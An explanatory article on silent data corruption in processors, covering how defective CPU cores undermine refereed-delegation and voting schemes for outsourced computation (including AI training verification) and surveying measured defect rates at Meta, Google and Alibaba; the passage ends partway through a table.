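# Silent data corruption in processors as a source of shared errors in delegated computation

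## What are silent data corruption and delegated computation?

Silent data corruption (SDC) occurs when computer hardware produces a wrong result without signaling an error. Delegated computation means running a task on someone else's computers and relying on the result. SDC is a problem for delegation because a server can return a wrong answer even when its operator does everything right, and a client who can't redo the work can often do little to check the answer except compare it with answers from other servers.

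*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a case at Facebook, now Meta. The company stored a database's files in compressed form and unpacked them on request using Spark, a system that splits a large job across many machines. Before unpacking a file, the software computed its size and skipped the file if the size was zero, since a valid file with contents can't have size zero. On some runs, the computed size was zero for files with valid contents. The software skipped them, rows went missing from the database, and the query system eventually reported data loss. This happened only occasionally when someone scheduled the same job, so the engineers at first had no reliable way to reproduce it.

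The engineers narrowed the search to one host by logging every step on every worker machine. The host looked healthy, with clean system event and kernel logs. They then cut the job down to run on that machine alone, but the failures remained intermittent. The job used many threads, which an operating system spreads over a CPU's cores (the separate processing units on one chip). When the job ran in a single thread, the randomness mostly disappeared, and core 59 gave wrong results every time for certain inputs. It returned 0 for the whole-number part of 1.1^53, which is 156, but correctly returned 142 for 1.1^52.

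Core 59 gave 0 instead of 1 for 1.1^3, but it also gave nonzero wrong answers, such as 1 instead of 0 for 1.1^-3 and 32,809 instead of 26,854 for 1.1^107. A nonzero wrong size is arguably worse for a database, because the software then writes a truncated file with no end-of-file marker and nothing links the damage back to a processor.

A flaw in one small part of a circuit can matter for one pattern of bits and not for another, which may be why 1.1^53 failed and 1.1^52 succeeded. The job was written in Scala, whose power function computes x^y as 2^(y·log₂x). The exponent of 2 is about 7.288 for 1.1^53 and about 7.150 for 1.1^52, so the two calculations probably run much the same instructions on different bits.

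Finding the faulty instruction took more work, because a compiler turns Scala into machine code only while the program runs, and the usual debugger can't step through it. The engineers printed the machine code, all 430,000 lines of it, and whittled it down to a 60-line test. When they added the test to their checks on the company's other machines, more machines failed it, according to Facebook's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021). So core 59 was not a one-off. (Failing the same test is a weaker thing than returning the same wrong number, though, and for a client who compares answers the difference matters a lot.)

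### The fail-stop assumption

Meta (2025) defines silent errors as cases where hardware miscomputes "without leaving detectable traces". Memory often carries error-correcting codes, extra bits that let the hardware detect and repair a flipped bit, and a CPU can raise a machine check exception when it detects an internal fault. Dixit and colleagues point out that the blocks that do the computing have very little of this protection. They are harder to protect because their output is supposed to differ from their input. A memory cell should return what was stored in it, so a few check bits are enough to expose a change. An adder produces a new number, so the hardware can't detect a wrong sum unless its designers build in a separate check.

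Most software assumes that processors don't silently corrupt data. This assumption, called fail-stop, comes from *Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983), which defines a processor that halts automatically on any internal failure, before the effects of the failure become visible. Schneider's *Byzantine Generals in Action* also requires that other processors can detect the halt and that part of the halted processor's storage survives for them to read. If such a machine stops, another can notice, read the saved data and carry on. Any answer that arrives is right, so a client who wants to tolerate k failures needs only k+1 machines and never has to compare their answers.

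Schlichting and Schneider treated fail-stop behaviour as something engineers have to construct, and even then only with high probability. Engineers later came to assume it by default, without constructing it. Govindaraju (2021), in *Cores that don't count*, Google's account of the same problem, calls the assumption a "fiction" from which good manufacturing had long insulated the industry. Google observed cores that had passed their factory tests and still miscomputed, which it calls "mercurial" cores. The flaw may sit in one component of the core, so a small change to a program can greatly change how reliable the machine is, presumably because the new version makes heavy use of a bad circuit that the old one rarely used. Updates to microcode, the CPU's own low-level instructions, don't always help.

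### Five causes of a wrong or differing answer

A client who receives two different answers can't tell from the numbers alone what went wrong, or whether anything did. People tend to confuse five different causes. The easiest way to distinguish them is to ask what would happen if someone reran the job, first on the same core and then on another chip of the same model.

| Cause | Same core, second run | Another chip of the same model |
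|---|---|---|
| Radiation flips a bit | Almost certainly right | Almost certainly right |
| Defective chip | Often wrong again on the same inputs | Usually right |
| Error in the chip's design | Wrong again under the same conditions | Wrong under the same conditions |
| Software bug | Usually wrong again | Usually wrong, and on other models too |
| Rounding difference | Valid, perhaps with different last digits | Valid, perhaps with different last digits |

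Radiation is the cause that researchers had studied most. A stray particle strikes a circuit and changes a bit without damaging the circuit. Dixit and colleagues cite an estimate of 50,000 failures per billion device-hours, or about one every 20,000 hours, for a type of on-chip memory without error correction. Error-correcting codes cut that rate by a factor of a thousand. Designers could concentrate on this kind of fault because they assumed that factory tests would catch chips with physical defects before they were sold, according to the blog of SIGARCH, the computer-architecture group of the Association for Computing Machinery. The reports from Google and Facebook undermined that assumption.

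A chip can be defective in several ways. The factory may etch some transistors unevenly, or a signal may arrive slightly too late. Some chips pass every test and go wrong after weeks or months of use, and others wear out in the parts that software uses most. Dixit and colleagues list all of these as causes, along with design mistakes such as a cache controller that misbehaves in one power state. That grouping is reasonable for a company that wants to find bad machines, but it's unhelpful for a client comparing servers, because a second chip of the same model is a good defence against a manufacturing flaw but doesn't protect against a design error, which is present in every copy.

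A software bug in the routine that computed file sizes would have made the database lose rows in the same way, even on working hardware. The evidence against a bug was that the wrong answers came from only one core.

The fifth cause, rounding, involves no fault of any kind. Computers usually store fractional and very large numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that says where the point goes. The usual 64-bit format keeps about 16 decimal digits, and the hardware rounds away whatever doesn't fit. As a result, addition stops obeying a rule that everyone learns at school, that (a+b)+c equals a+(b+c). Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives a short example, with a = 0.1, b = 10^20 and c = −10^20:

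(0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 = 0

0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) = 0.1

In the first line, the exact value of the bracket would need 22 digits. Neighbouring 64-bit numbers near 10^20 are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 changes nothing, and the subtraction then gives zero. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, leaving 0.1. Both computers followed the arithmetic standard. The effect also occurs in sums that aren't contrived. Thinking Machines took eight numbers that add up to zero, summed them in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results, all tiny.

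The order of addition changes because fast processors split a long sum into pieces, and how they split it can depend on how much other work they are doing. The same post reports that a GPU repeating one matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical bits every time. But when an AI company's server handles more requests at once, the software may split the sums differently, so a customer who sends the same request twice can get different output. Two servers can therefore return different results when neither is wrong. Whether the difference stays small depends on the program, since some calculations shrink it and others amplify it.

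### Giving the job to several servers

People often delegate computation because they lack the machines to do it themselves. A scientist may have more data than her computers can process, or a small company may want to run a large AI model. These clients can't check the result by recomputing it, so they give the same job to several servers and compare the answers.

Volunteer computing has worked like this for years. *BOINC* (Anderson, 2019) describes the software behind most such projects, in which about 700,000 privately owned devices were running jobs for scientists. A volunteer's computer might return a wrong result because of hardware errors or a malicious user. In the basic scheme, BOINC therefore sends each job to two unrelated computers and accepts the outputs if they agree. Otherwise, it sends the job to a third computer and continues until enough results match or it reaches a limit.

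Rounding complicates this, because two honest volunteers with different processors may return different digits. For programs where the differences stay small, a project can supply its own function that treats two results as equal if they fall within a tolerance. Physical simulations usually amplify small differences, so BOINC can send every copy of such a job to computers of the same class, which in the strictest version means the same CPU model. This makes the outputs comparable, but a design error in that model would affect every copy, so agreement is weaker evidence that the result is correct.

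Core 59 gives reason to question another BOINC refinement. Running everything twice at least halves the available computing power, so BOINC counts how many results in a row from each computer have passed the comparison. Past a threshold, it duplicates that computer's jobs less often as the count grows, with the chance of a check falling towards zero. Anderson argues that this keeps the error rate low even with malicious volunteers, and that seems right for computers whose behaviour doesn't change. But chips age, and if a processor develops a fault after a thousand correct jobs, BOINC will by then be checking very few of its results.

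One way to settle differing answers is to take a vote. If at most m servers can be wrong, the client needs 2m+1 of them so that correct answers always outnumber wrong ones. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) proved the better-known result that more than two-thirds of the participants must be loyal, which means at least 3m+1 in total. That problem is harder because the participants must agree by passing messages, and a traitor can tell different people different things. With three participants, one who hears "attack" from the commander and "he said retreat" from the other lieutenant can't work out which of them is lying. A client who collects every answer herself doesn't face this problem, so a simple majority is enough.

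The other approach requires only one honest server. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) showed that a client with little computing power can then determine the correct answer, even if nine out of ten servers return the same wrong one. When answers differ, the protocol traces the disagreement to a single step small enough for the client to recompute, so the result doesn't depend on a majority vote. A later version of the work, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), gave the method its name. *Refereed Learning* (2025) traces the underlying model, with a weak verifier and competing provers of whom one is honest, to work by Feige and colleagues in the late 1980s. It adds that one of the newer protocols is now used commercially to give competing parties a reason to tell the truth.

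When a protocol assumes that at least one server out of ten is honest, the client is guaranteed the correct answer only if the honest server's answer is correct. Hiring one company with a good reputation might satisfy the honesty assumption, but it doesn't ensure that the company's answer is correct. Lamport and colleagues make the equivalent premise explicit: "a loyal general correctly executes his algorithm". The operator of the machine with core 59 was honest in the ordinary sense, having wanted the right answer, run the right program and reported the output.

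A server with a bad core can be counted as a dishonest one, and Lamport and colleagues do intend their traitors to stand for malfunctioning components as well as malicious ones. The theorems still hold under this definition, but the client's reasons for believing their premises may not. She can judge a company by its reputation and its contracts, but she can learn little from either about one core among thousands that the company itself believes to be sound. If every server returns the same wrong answer, voting and dispute-settling protocols both accept it, because the servers don't disagree. It is therefore unclear how far a client can rely on a guarantee that assumes an honest majority or a single honest server.

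## What happens when a server in a refereed protocol has a defective processor?

In a refereed protocol, if one server has a defective processor and another computes everything correctly, the defective server loses the dispute and the client gets the right answer. The client can still get a wrong answer if every server makes an error, or if the referee does. The details depend on how the referee settles disagreements.

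A program runs as a long series of small steps. Its state at any moment (everything in memory and in the processor's registers) determines what the next step does. Two servers that run the same program on the same input start in the same state. If they finish with different answers, their states must have matched before some step and differed after it. At most one server can have carried out that step correctly. The client acts as the referee by doing that step herself to find out which server, if either, was right.

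van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2014), in *VerSum*, describe how the search works in Quin, the prototype that Canetti and colleagues built for ordinary Windows programs. For a program of n steps, the client asks both servers for their state after n/2 steps. If the states match, she asks about step 3n/4, and if they differ, about step n/4. She keeps halving the interval until the servers agree on the state after some step m and disagree on the state after step m+1. A program with a trillion steps takes about 40 questions. She can also ask for several states at once, as in TrueBit, a design for outsourcing computation from the Ethereum blockchain that Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017), in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, set out. If a server gives c states per round, a program of t steps takes log t / log c rounds, so with 100 states per round a trillion steps take only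 six.

A full state can be many gigabytes, so the servers send hashes instead. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short string, and it is collision-resistant if nobody can feasibly find two inputs that give the same string. Sending the hash of a state therefore commits a server to that state, so it can't substitute another after seeing later questions. To let the client check one step without receiving the whole state, the servers hash the state in pieces, then repeatedly hash the results in pairs until one hash remains, which forms a Merkle tree. A server can later reveal only the pieces that the disputed step uses and the hashes that connect them to the top of the tree, and the client can confirm that those pieces belong to the committed state.

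The one-honest-server theorem in *Refereed delegation of computation* covers any efficiently computable function, and the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the program's length. As van den Hooff and colleagues point out, the other servers may all work together to deceive the client, and she doesn't need to know which server is honest. This works because a server that does everything correctly can't lose a dispute. In *Outsourcing Computation*, Kong, Peikert and colleagues (2019) prove for a similar protocol that, whatever the opponent does, the referee's own calculation matches the correct server's result at the disputed step.

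Spelled out, the guarantee needs four things:

- At least one server follows the protocol, and its processor gets every step right.
- The hash function is collision-resistant, and the dishonest servers don't have the enormous computing power needed to break it.
- The program is deterministic, so that two correct runs pass through exactly the same states.
- The referee does her own small share of the work correctly.

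Hardware faults can break the first and last of these without anyone cheating. Van den Hooff and colleagues describe a similar situation. They say that the client in effect assumes the operators are honest, since there is no point in hiring dishonest ones, but worries that someone might have compromised or coerced an individual server. A defective chip also means that the client can't trust a server even though its operator is honest.

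### How Verde settles disputes over AI training

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) adapts refereed delegation to machine learning. Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, over a long series of steps. Each step consists of many operators, such as matrix multiplications, linked in a graph that shows where each operator's output goes. Hashing the weights and other training data of a model with eight billion parameters takes about 15 seconds, so doing it after every step would add a lot of time. The referee may also be unable to run even one training step herself.

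Verde narrows the dispute in two phases. During training, each server saves checkpoints of its state at intervals. If the final hashes differ, the servers send the hashes of their checkpoints and the referee finds the first pair that doesn't match. Both servers then re-run the segment after the last checkpoint they agree on, saving checkpoints at shorter intervals. They repeat this until only one training step is in dispute. With 20 checkpoints at each level, the re-running adds up to less than 6% of the original training. With 100, it is about 1%, but the checkpoints of an eight-billion-parameter model then take up a few terabytes.

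In the other phase, each server sends a hash for every operator in the disputed step, in a fixed order. These hashes must combine into the checkpoint hash that the server sent earlier, so it cannot change its claims partway through. The referee finds the first operator on which the servers differ and asks both to describe it in full, giving its operation, its connections and the hashes of its input and output data. Her next step depends on where the descriptions differ.

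| What differs | How the referee decides |
|---|---|
| The operation or its connections | She compares both versions with the model that the client specified |
| The hash of an input | She checks it against its origin, either the starting checkpoint or the output of an earlier operator, both of which the servers agree on |
| The hash of an output | She recomputes the operator |

She has to do some of the model's arithmetic only if the outputs differ, and computing a single operator takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. If at least one server is honest, she accepts its output and proves that the others reported wrong ones. Like the original theorem, this guarantee assumes that correct runs match bit for bit, which Arun and colleagues achieve with a library that fixes the order of the arithmetic.

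The papers on refereed protocols never discuss defective processors, so what happens when a server has one must be inferred from the algorithms, except where a paper states the outcome.

### A worked example

The faulty core in Facebook's database case computed Int(1.1^53), the whole-number part of 1.1^53, as 0 instead of 156, but it computed Int(1.1^52) correctly. Suppose a client wants Int(1.1^52) + Int(1.1^53) and hires two servers, one healthy and one that happens to run the job on such a core.

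| Step | Operation | Healthy server | Faulty server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a = Int(1.1^52) | a = 142 | a = 142 |
| 2 | b = Int(1.1^53) | a = 142, b = 156 | a = 142, b = 0 |
| 3 | s = a + b | s = 298 | s = 142 |
| 4 | Output s | 298 | 142 |

The answers differ, so the client starts a dispute. She asks both servers for a hash of their state after step 2, and the hashes don't match. The hashes after step 1 do match, so the servers must have diverged in step 2. She computes Int(1.1^53) herself, gets 156, rejects the faulty server and accepts the other server's answer, 298. She has done only one of the four steps, and she would still do only one in a job with billions of steps.

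The answer 142 doesn't look suspicious, and the faulty server's addition is correct, since 142 + 0 is 142. If the client had hired only that server and checked one random step, she would have caught the error one time in four, and almost never in a job with billions of steps. The second server makes the search efficient because the client can compare the two servers' states to find where to look.

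In Verde's terms, the servers agree on the operation and its inputs in step 2 but not on the output, so the referee has to recompute it. If a dishonest server had computed a smaller power to save effort, say 1.1^3, it would have committed to a different input, and the referee could have resolved the dispute without calculating any power. But a dishonest server that reported 0 would look exactly like the server with the faulty core.

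### When only one server is defective

The worked example generalizes to any number of broken servers, because the theorem applies as long as one server gets everything right. Arun and colleagues treat servers with the same output as a single party, so one correct server defeats even a large group with the same wrong answer in a single dispute.

A defective core can also make errors outside the calculation the client requested. Suppose a server trains a model correctly but then miscomputes the hash of the final checkpoint. Its hash differs from the other server's, which starts a dispute. The server loses because it can't produce operator hashes that combine into the wrong hash it sent. The client still receives the correct model if the other server computed it correctly, but otherwise she may have rejected the only correct answer. The requirement that one server compute correctly therefore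 has to include its hashes.

### When both servers return the same wrong answer

If both servers run the example on cores that return 0 for Int(1.1^53), both answer 142 and no dispute starts. Verde's algorithm first compares the two final hashes and stops if they are equal. *Specular* (2022), a paper on checking blockchain computations, explains that the client can accept matching answers at once because one of the servers is assumed to be honest. The client could have exposed the error by calculating 1.1^53 herself, but under the protocol she has no reason to calculate anything when the answers match.

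Kong and colleagues try to prevent servers from colluding on a wrong answer by rewarding a server that breaks the agreement. If two servers give the same answer, each gets its normal fee. If they disagree, the referee investigates and pays a correct server more than twice that fee and an incorrect one nothing. Operators who have agreed to make up an answer therefore each have a strong incentive to do the computation properly and collect the reward. This deters collusion, but it doesn't help when defective cores in both servers produce the same wrong answer, because neither operator knows the answer is wrong and both collect their normal fees.

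Kong and colleagues' protocol does help when two servers make different errors but reach the same wrong answer. Suppose the client only wants to know whether the sum in the example exceeds 200. One server gets 0 for Int(1.1^53) and a sum of 142, and the other gets 1 and a sum of 143. Both answer "no" when the correct answer is "yes". A client who compares only the answers would accept "no". The protocol requires each server to commit at the outset to every state in its run, along with the answer. Here those commitments differ, so the referee investigates, computes the correct value of 156 and finds both servers wrong. Verde checks more than the answer but less than every state, since its final hash covers every operator in the last training step but covers earlier steps only through their effect on the weights. That is probably enough for training, where an early error usually changes some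 of the final weights. It might not be enough for a job with a yes-or-no answer, where many different errors can lead to the same output.

Arun and colleagues briefly mention errors that servers share. They say that clients need a pool of servers "unlikely to collude or suffer related faults" to make it likely that at least one is honest, and they cite servers that use the same outside data centre as an example of the risk. They list this among the practical challenges of deploying Verde. It deserves more prominence, because a client who chooses two companies with no reason to collude may still get servers with related faults.

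### When both servers are wrong in different ways

Even when the servers disagree, the client can receive a wrong answer, because the referee looks for only one error. Suppose the faulty server in the example again reports 142, and the other server gets both powers right but adds them incorrectly and reports 299. Their states first differ after step 2. The referee computes 156, finds that the second server was right about that step, and accepts 299. She doesn't check the addition, because the only server that could have disputed it has already lost.

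Arun and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that if all k servers are dishonest, the referee still exposes k−1 of them but accepts an incorrect output from the last. Kong and colleagues likewise note that their lemma doesn't rule out a win for one of two dishonest servers. When hardware faults cause two servers to err at different steps, the one that errs first usually loses, because the other was still correct at that point. So the referee tends to pick the server that went wrong later, regardless of whose answer is closer to the truth.

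A similar thing can happen in *Refereed Learning*, where a client wants to know which of two AI models is more accurate and asks two provers to look up many values for her. If they disagree about any value, she looks up one disputed value herself and then uses all the values from the prover that was right. This is sound if one prover is always right. If each has a processor that is occasionally wrong, she rejects one prover over a single wrong value and accepts all of the other's errors. For this task the damage is probably small, since a few wrong values among thousands will rarely change which model is judged more accurate. In a long calculation where each step depends on the one before, a single error can make the final result wrong.

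The client is better off if both servers go wrong at the same step. If one reports 0 for Int(1.1^53) and the other reports 1, neither matches the 156 she computes herself. Under the rules of Kong and colleagues, both servers lose, so she knows she has no reliable answer. Arun and colleagues describe a referee who always selects one of the outputs, but she could easily be allowed to reject them all.

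In principle, a client could also use the dispute to correct the losing server. Once the referee has established that b is 156, the server that reported 142 could continue from that value and get 298. This contradicts the other server's 299, so a new dispute would begin over the addition, and the referee would confirm 298. The client would then have the right answer even though both servers had made errors. With this method, an error survives only if both servers make the same one at the same step. However, a malicious server could prolong the process by introducing a new error after every correction, so the client would need to limit the number of attempts.

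### When the fault doesn't come back

Some defective processors make errors only occasionally. This matters for Verde because servers don't keep a complete record of their training runs. They keep some checkpoints and re-run the parts in between if there is a dispute, so the referee examines a re-run that may not contain the same errors as the run that produced the answer.

A server can lose a dispute because of a single processor error that it can't reproduce. Suppose two servers run the same job of 1,000 training steps with a checkpoint every 100 steps, and one server's processor makes an error in step 130 and never again. Their hashes match at step 100 and differ at step 200, so both servers re-run steps 101 to 200 and record a checkpoint every 10 steps. This time the processor makes no error, and the hashes match at every checkpoint up to step 190. The server also gets the correct state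 at step 200, but it can't replace the wrong hash it already committed to. The dispute therefore narrows to steps 191 to 200 and then to step 200 alone. The server must now send operator hashes that combine into its old checkpoint hash, and it loses because it can't do this without reproducing the error.

The client still gets the right answer, but the referee has traced the dispute to step 200, when the error was in step 130. An engineer who tests the operators in step 200 will find nothing wrong with them.

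A fault that appears only during the re-run is worse. Suppose an honest server trained the model correctly, while its opponent cheated at step 150. When they re-run steps 101 to 200, the honest server's processor makes an error in step 130. The first mismatch is now at step 130, where the cheating server is still correct, so they re-run steps 121 to 130. If the error recurs, the referee recomputes the operator and sides with the cheating server. If it doesn't recur, the honest server can't reproduce the hash it just sent. Either way, the honest server loses and the client accepts the cheating server's model, even though the honest server had given her the right one. The guarantee therefore requires an honest server's processor to work correctly during the dispute as well as during the original job.

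The re-run is only a few percent of the job, so an error there should be much rarer than an error in the original training. A server can also guard against such an error by comparing the end of its re-run with the hash it originally sent, before it sends the referee anything new. If they differ, one of its two runs was wrong, and it can repeat the segment on another machine to find out which. How often it can do this depends on the deadlines. In TrueBit, for example, a participant that doesn't respond in time loses immediately.

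In Kong and colleagues' protocol, a server that keeps the full record it committed to can avoid the re-run. An error that happened once is still in the record, so the referee can trace it to the right step. But the record contains the complete state after every step, which would be far too much to store when each state is many gigabytes.

### When the referee's processor is defective

Teutsch and Reitwießner explicitly assume that the judges in their system always decide correctly. A faulty referee is most dangerous when her error matches a server's error. If the client in the worked example runs her check on a core that also gives 0 for Int(1.1^53), she rejects the healthy server and accepts 142. If her core gives some other wrong value, such as 7, it matches neither server. Under the rules of Kong and colleagues, she would then reject both, losing a correct answer but not accepting a wrong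 one.

This risk matters even though the referee does very little of the computation, because her share isn't a random sample of it. The search leads her to a step that some server got wrong. If a hardware fault caused the error, at least one processor can't do that calculation reliably. If her processor has the same flaw, she will be running it on just the kind of input that triggers the flaw. A client who acts as her own referee should therefore avoid checking the step on the same kind of hardware as the servers.

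She can recompute the disputed step on several different machines, or with different software, because it takes very little computation compared with the original job. TrueBit has a similar safeguard built in. Ethereum's miners judge disputes collectively, so one miner with a bad core wouldn't change the result.

### Should an honest server pay for a bad chip?

The hashes and values that the referee receives don't show whether an error was deliberate. Arun and colleagues call every server that loses a dispute dishonest, although the referee has proved only that the server reported an incorrect output. The difference hardly matters to the client, but it matters a great deal to the server if losing a dispute costs money.

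Kong and colleagues pay a losing server nothing, so an honest operator with a defective core bears the full cost of the job. They say that an honest server always comes out ahead in their system, even against an irrational opponent, but this can only be true of servers whose hardware works. TrueBit's penalties are heavier. A server that offers a solution must put down a deposit that covers, among other things, a refund of the client's verification fee if the solution is wrong. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate this fee at 5 to 50 times the cost of doing the task. At the upper end, an honest server that loses one dispute in every 1,000 tasks would pay an amount equal to about 5% of its computing costs in refunds alone. Checking other people's work is also risky, since a checker with a defective processor may challenge a correct answer in good faith and then have to pay for the false alarm.

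Teutsch and Reitwießner justify their system by arguing that participants break the rules for money and that there is "no reason to expect arbitrary errors". They wrote this in 2017, before the reports from Google and Facebook. A defective core produces arbitrary errors, and a fine can't deter an operator from making a mistake it doesn't know about.

Fining honest servers for hardware errors can still be reasonable. If operators could escape a fine by blaming their hardware, every cheat would do so, and the referee couldn't tell who was lying. Asking the server to repeat the step doesn't help, because a cheat can give the right value the second time. Operators can also test their processors much more easily than clients can, and the prospect of a fine gives them a reason to.

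On the other hand, the losses would fall very unevenly. Most operators would never pay, while one with a single bad core might repeatedly lose its deposit. A large company can absorb these losses, but an operator with a handful of machines might leave, and the client would have fewer independent servers to choose from. It therefore seems sensible to set fines high enough to make cheating unprofitable and testing worthwhile, but not to ban a server permanently for losing one dispute.

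An honest operator that loses a dispute also learns which operation went wrong and on what inputs. If the fault is repeatable, the operator can run that operation on those inputs to test the rest of its machines. Facebook's engineers needed a long search to produce a similarly short test for their faulty core.

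## How many CPUs are silently defective, and how do they fail?

Large operators have found silent defects in between one in 3,000 and one in 1,000 CPUs. The true rate is probably higher, because operators can only count the defective chips that their tests catch. Most of these chips compute nearly everything correctly and fail only on certain operations under certain conditions, which is how they pass the factory's tests.

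### Why a chip fails only some of the time

A CPU works in step with a clock, which at 3 GHz ticks every third of a nanosecond. Between ticks, signals travel along paths through chains of transistors, and at the next tick small storage cells record whatever values have arrived. If a signal comes late, the cell records the wrong value and nothing reports an error. Engineers call a path marginal if its signal only just arrives in time.

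A signal's delay can depend on the data. In binary, 7 + 1 is 0111 + 0001. The rightmost column produces a carry, which passes through two more columns before it reaches the last one and gives 1000, or 8. The sum 8 + 1 needs no carry, so an adder with a slow carry path could get 8 + 1 right and return 0 for 7 + 1. Real adders use shortcuts, but some sums still take longer than others. The result can also depend on the previous operation. If the slow wire still holds a 1 from that operation, the late signal changes nothing and the answer is correct.

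Several things can make a path slow. Manufacturing varies slightly across a chip, so some transistors switch more slowly than others, and a physical flaw can weaken a connection without breaking it. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) separates these flaws from ageing, which also affects healthy chips. Keeping a transistor switched on gradually raises the voltage it needs, and fast-moving electrons damage its insulation. Designers leave margins of voltage and speed to allow for ageing. Early-life failures, in which a weak chip passes its tests but soon goes wrong, fall somewhere between manufacturing flaws and ageing.

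Operating conditions can use up the remaining margin. A faster clock gives signals less time to arrive. Heat usually slows them, and so does a lower voltage, which also makes circuits more sensitive to electrical noise from the rest of the chip. Processors usually lower their voltage when they lower their clock speed, so running a suspect chip more slowly doesn't necessarily make it safer.

To find every defect that silently corrupts data, a factory would have to try every operation with many inputs, in many orders, and at many temperatures and voltages. Because testing costs money, it tests each chip only briefly.

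### The same instruction can give different results

A permanent flaw in a processor may not give the same wrong answer every time. Vavelidou and colleagues, who work at Stanford and Google, show why with a simulated processor. They forced one control signal to stay on permanently. The signal marks the next instruction's first input as ready. They then ran the same multiplication twice in a row. The first one started before its input had arrived from memory and used 0 instead. The input had arrived by the time the second one ran, so the result was correct.

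The researchers looked for the same behaviour in real hardware by duplicating many instructions in ordinary programs and comparing the two results. Google had taken more than 3,000 servers out of service for suspicious behaviour, and this method found errors in 100 of them. On 14 servers they studied at length, both copies were wrong in 24% of the mismatches, but in different ways.

Such faults are hard to reproduce. The researchers took instructions that had failed on the 14 servers and ran each one alone in a loop for 100 hours on every core, including with the inputs that had originally failed. Only one server produced errors. Another produced them only when the failing instruction ran within a short sequence of others, and the rest only when they ran longer programs. The fault in core 59 at Facebook was easier to reproduce, since a 60-line test triggered it reliably.

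This method can't detect a fault that gives both copies the same wrong result, so it tends to make faults look less consistent than they are. But the programs' own checks, which can catch consistent errors, found only six servers that the duplicated instructions missed. Consistent faults are also easier to catch at the factory, so we would expect them to be rarer among chips in use.

### How many defective CPUs operators have found

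Google's 2021 paper reported a few defective cores per several thousand machines. Dixit and colleagues reported hundreds of defective CPUs among hundreds of thousands of Facebook machines, after more than 18 months of monitoring. According to VentureBeat's *How Meta detects and mitigates silent errors*, Meta later reported a rate of one in a thousand silicon devices and attributed the errors to the silicon itself rather than cosmic rays.

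The most detailed count comes from Alibaba's cloud business. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, tested more than a million processors in 28 data centres over 32 months. They used 633 test programs from the chips' manufacturer, some of which repeat one instruction while others imitate whole applications. They found 3.61 defective processors per 10,000, or about one in 2,800, and the manufacturer confirmed every one.

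| When Alibaba tested | Defective CPUs per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| On delivery from the factory | 0.776 |
| On delivery to the data centre | 0.180 |
| On reinstalling a machine's software before production | 2.306 |
| In regular tests during production | 0.348 |
| Total | 3.610 |

The first three rows add up to 3.262, so Alibaba caught about 90% of the defective chips before they went into production. That split doesn't separate factory flaws from ageing. Wang, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in Processors for Mitigating its Effects*, a longer account of the same work, that reinstallation tests come after a chip's first deployment, so they can catch chips that have gone wrong in use. These tests also run offline with more time than the regular tests, so they may catch old flaws that earlier tests missed. We can't tell from the figures how much each contributes.

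Of the faults that appeared after deployment, 93.75% came in the first three years, many of them in the first few weeks. Alibaba gives its older machines less work and retires them after about five years, so it has few opportunities to see them fail. These figures therefore don't show that chips become safer with age.

The rate also depends heavily on the microarchitecture, the internal design that all chips of one model share. Among nine microarchitectures at Alibaba, it ranged from 0.082 to 9.29 per 10,000, a factor of more than 100, and newer chips were no better. At Meta the differences were much smaller. *Veritas* (Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the University of Athens and Meta, compared four models with large samples and found that the best had about two-thirds the defect rate of the worst. Meta didn't publish the actual rates, so outsiders can't tell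 whether its chips were like Alibaba's better or worse models.

### Why the rates aren't directly comparable

The companies counted different units. Suppose Google had found three defective cores in 3,000 machines, each with two CPUs of 50 cores. The rate could be given as one in 1,000 machines, one in 2,000 CPUs or one in 100,000 cores. Meta's later figure is for "silicon devices", although Chatzopoulos and colleagues treat it as a rate for CPUs.

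The companies also had different standards of proof. Alibaba counted a chip only after the manufacturer had confirmed the fault, while the Meta data in *Veritas* include any device that corrupted a result once, in a test or in production. They also bought different models, used different tests and ran them for different lengths of time. Any of these differences could produce a threefold gap between Alibaba's rate and Meta's.

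All the counts miss some defective chips. Wang and colleagues know of some that their 633 programs can't detect, because the faults appear only when several threads compete for the same data in complicated ways. Vavelidou and colleagues tested 20 servers, each of which had failed at least one earlier test, for more than 2,000 hours each. Six never produced an error in these tests. Short routine tests will surely miss other defective chips, since even months of testing can miss one that has already failed.

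Chip makers try to keep defects to 100 per million in commercial products, according to SIGARCH. Alibaba's rate is 361 per million and Meta's is about 1,000. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, a Google paper by Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), puts the number of defective chips that escape factory tests at at least ten times the industry's target, for every type of compute chip in data centres.

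A server in a delegation protocol may be a company that spreads the job over many machines. If a fraction p of CPUs is defective, the chance that a job on 1,000 randomly chosen CPUs includes a defective one is 1 − (1 − p)^1000. That chance is 63% at Meta's rate of one in a thousand and 30% at Alibaba's rate. It falls to about 3% if pre-production tests have removed most of the defective chips and only Alibaba's 0.348 per 10,000 remain. A defective chip may do its share of the job without an error, so these are upper limits on the chance of a wrong answer from chips that the tests can find.

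### Which operations go wrong

Wang and colleagues kept 27 defective processors for closer study and recorded more than 10,000 silent errors. The errors involved five features: integer and logic operations, floating-point arithmetic, vector operations (which apply one instruction to several numbers at once), cache coherence and transactional memory. Cache coherence keeps the cores' separate copies of recently used data in agreement. Transactional memory lets a program make several changes to memory as a single unit.

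Nineteen of the processors made errors in arithmetic or logic, the other eight failed to keep data consistent between threads, and none did both. In one case from production, a program wrote data and a checksum to a buffer shared with another program. Because of a coherence fault, the second program sometimes read data that didn't match the checksum, even though every calculation was correct.

The processors varied a great deal in how much was wrong with them, as four examples from the study show:

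| Processor | Defective cores | Tests failed, out of 633 | Work affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIX1 | 16 | 25 | Matrices, checksums, text, large integers |
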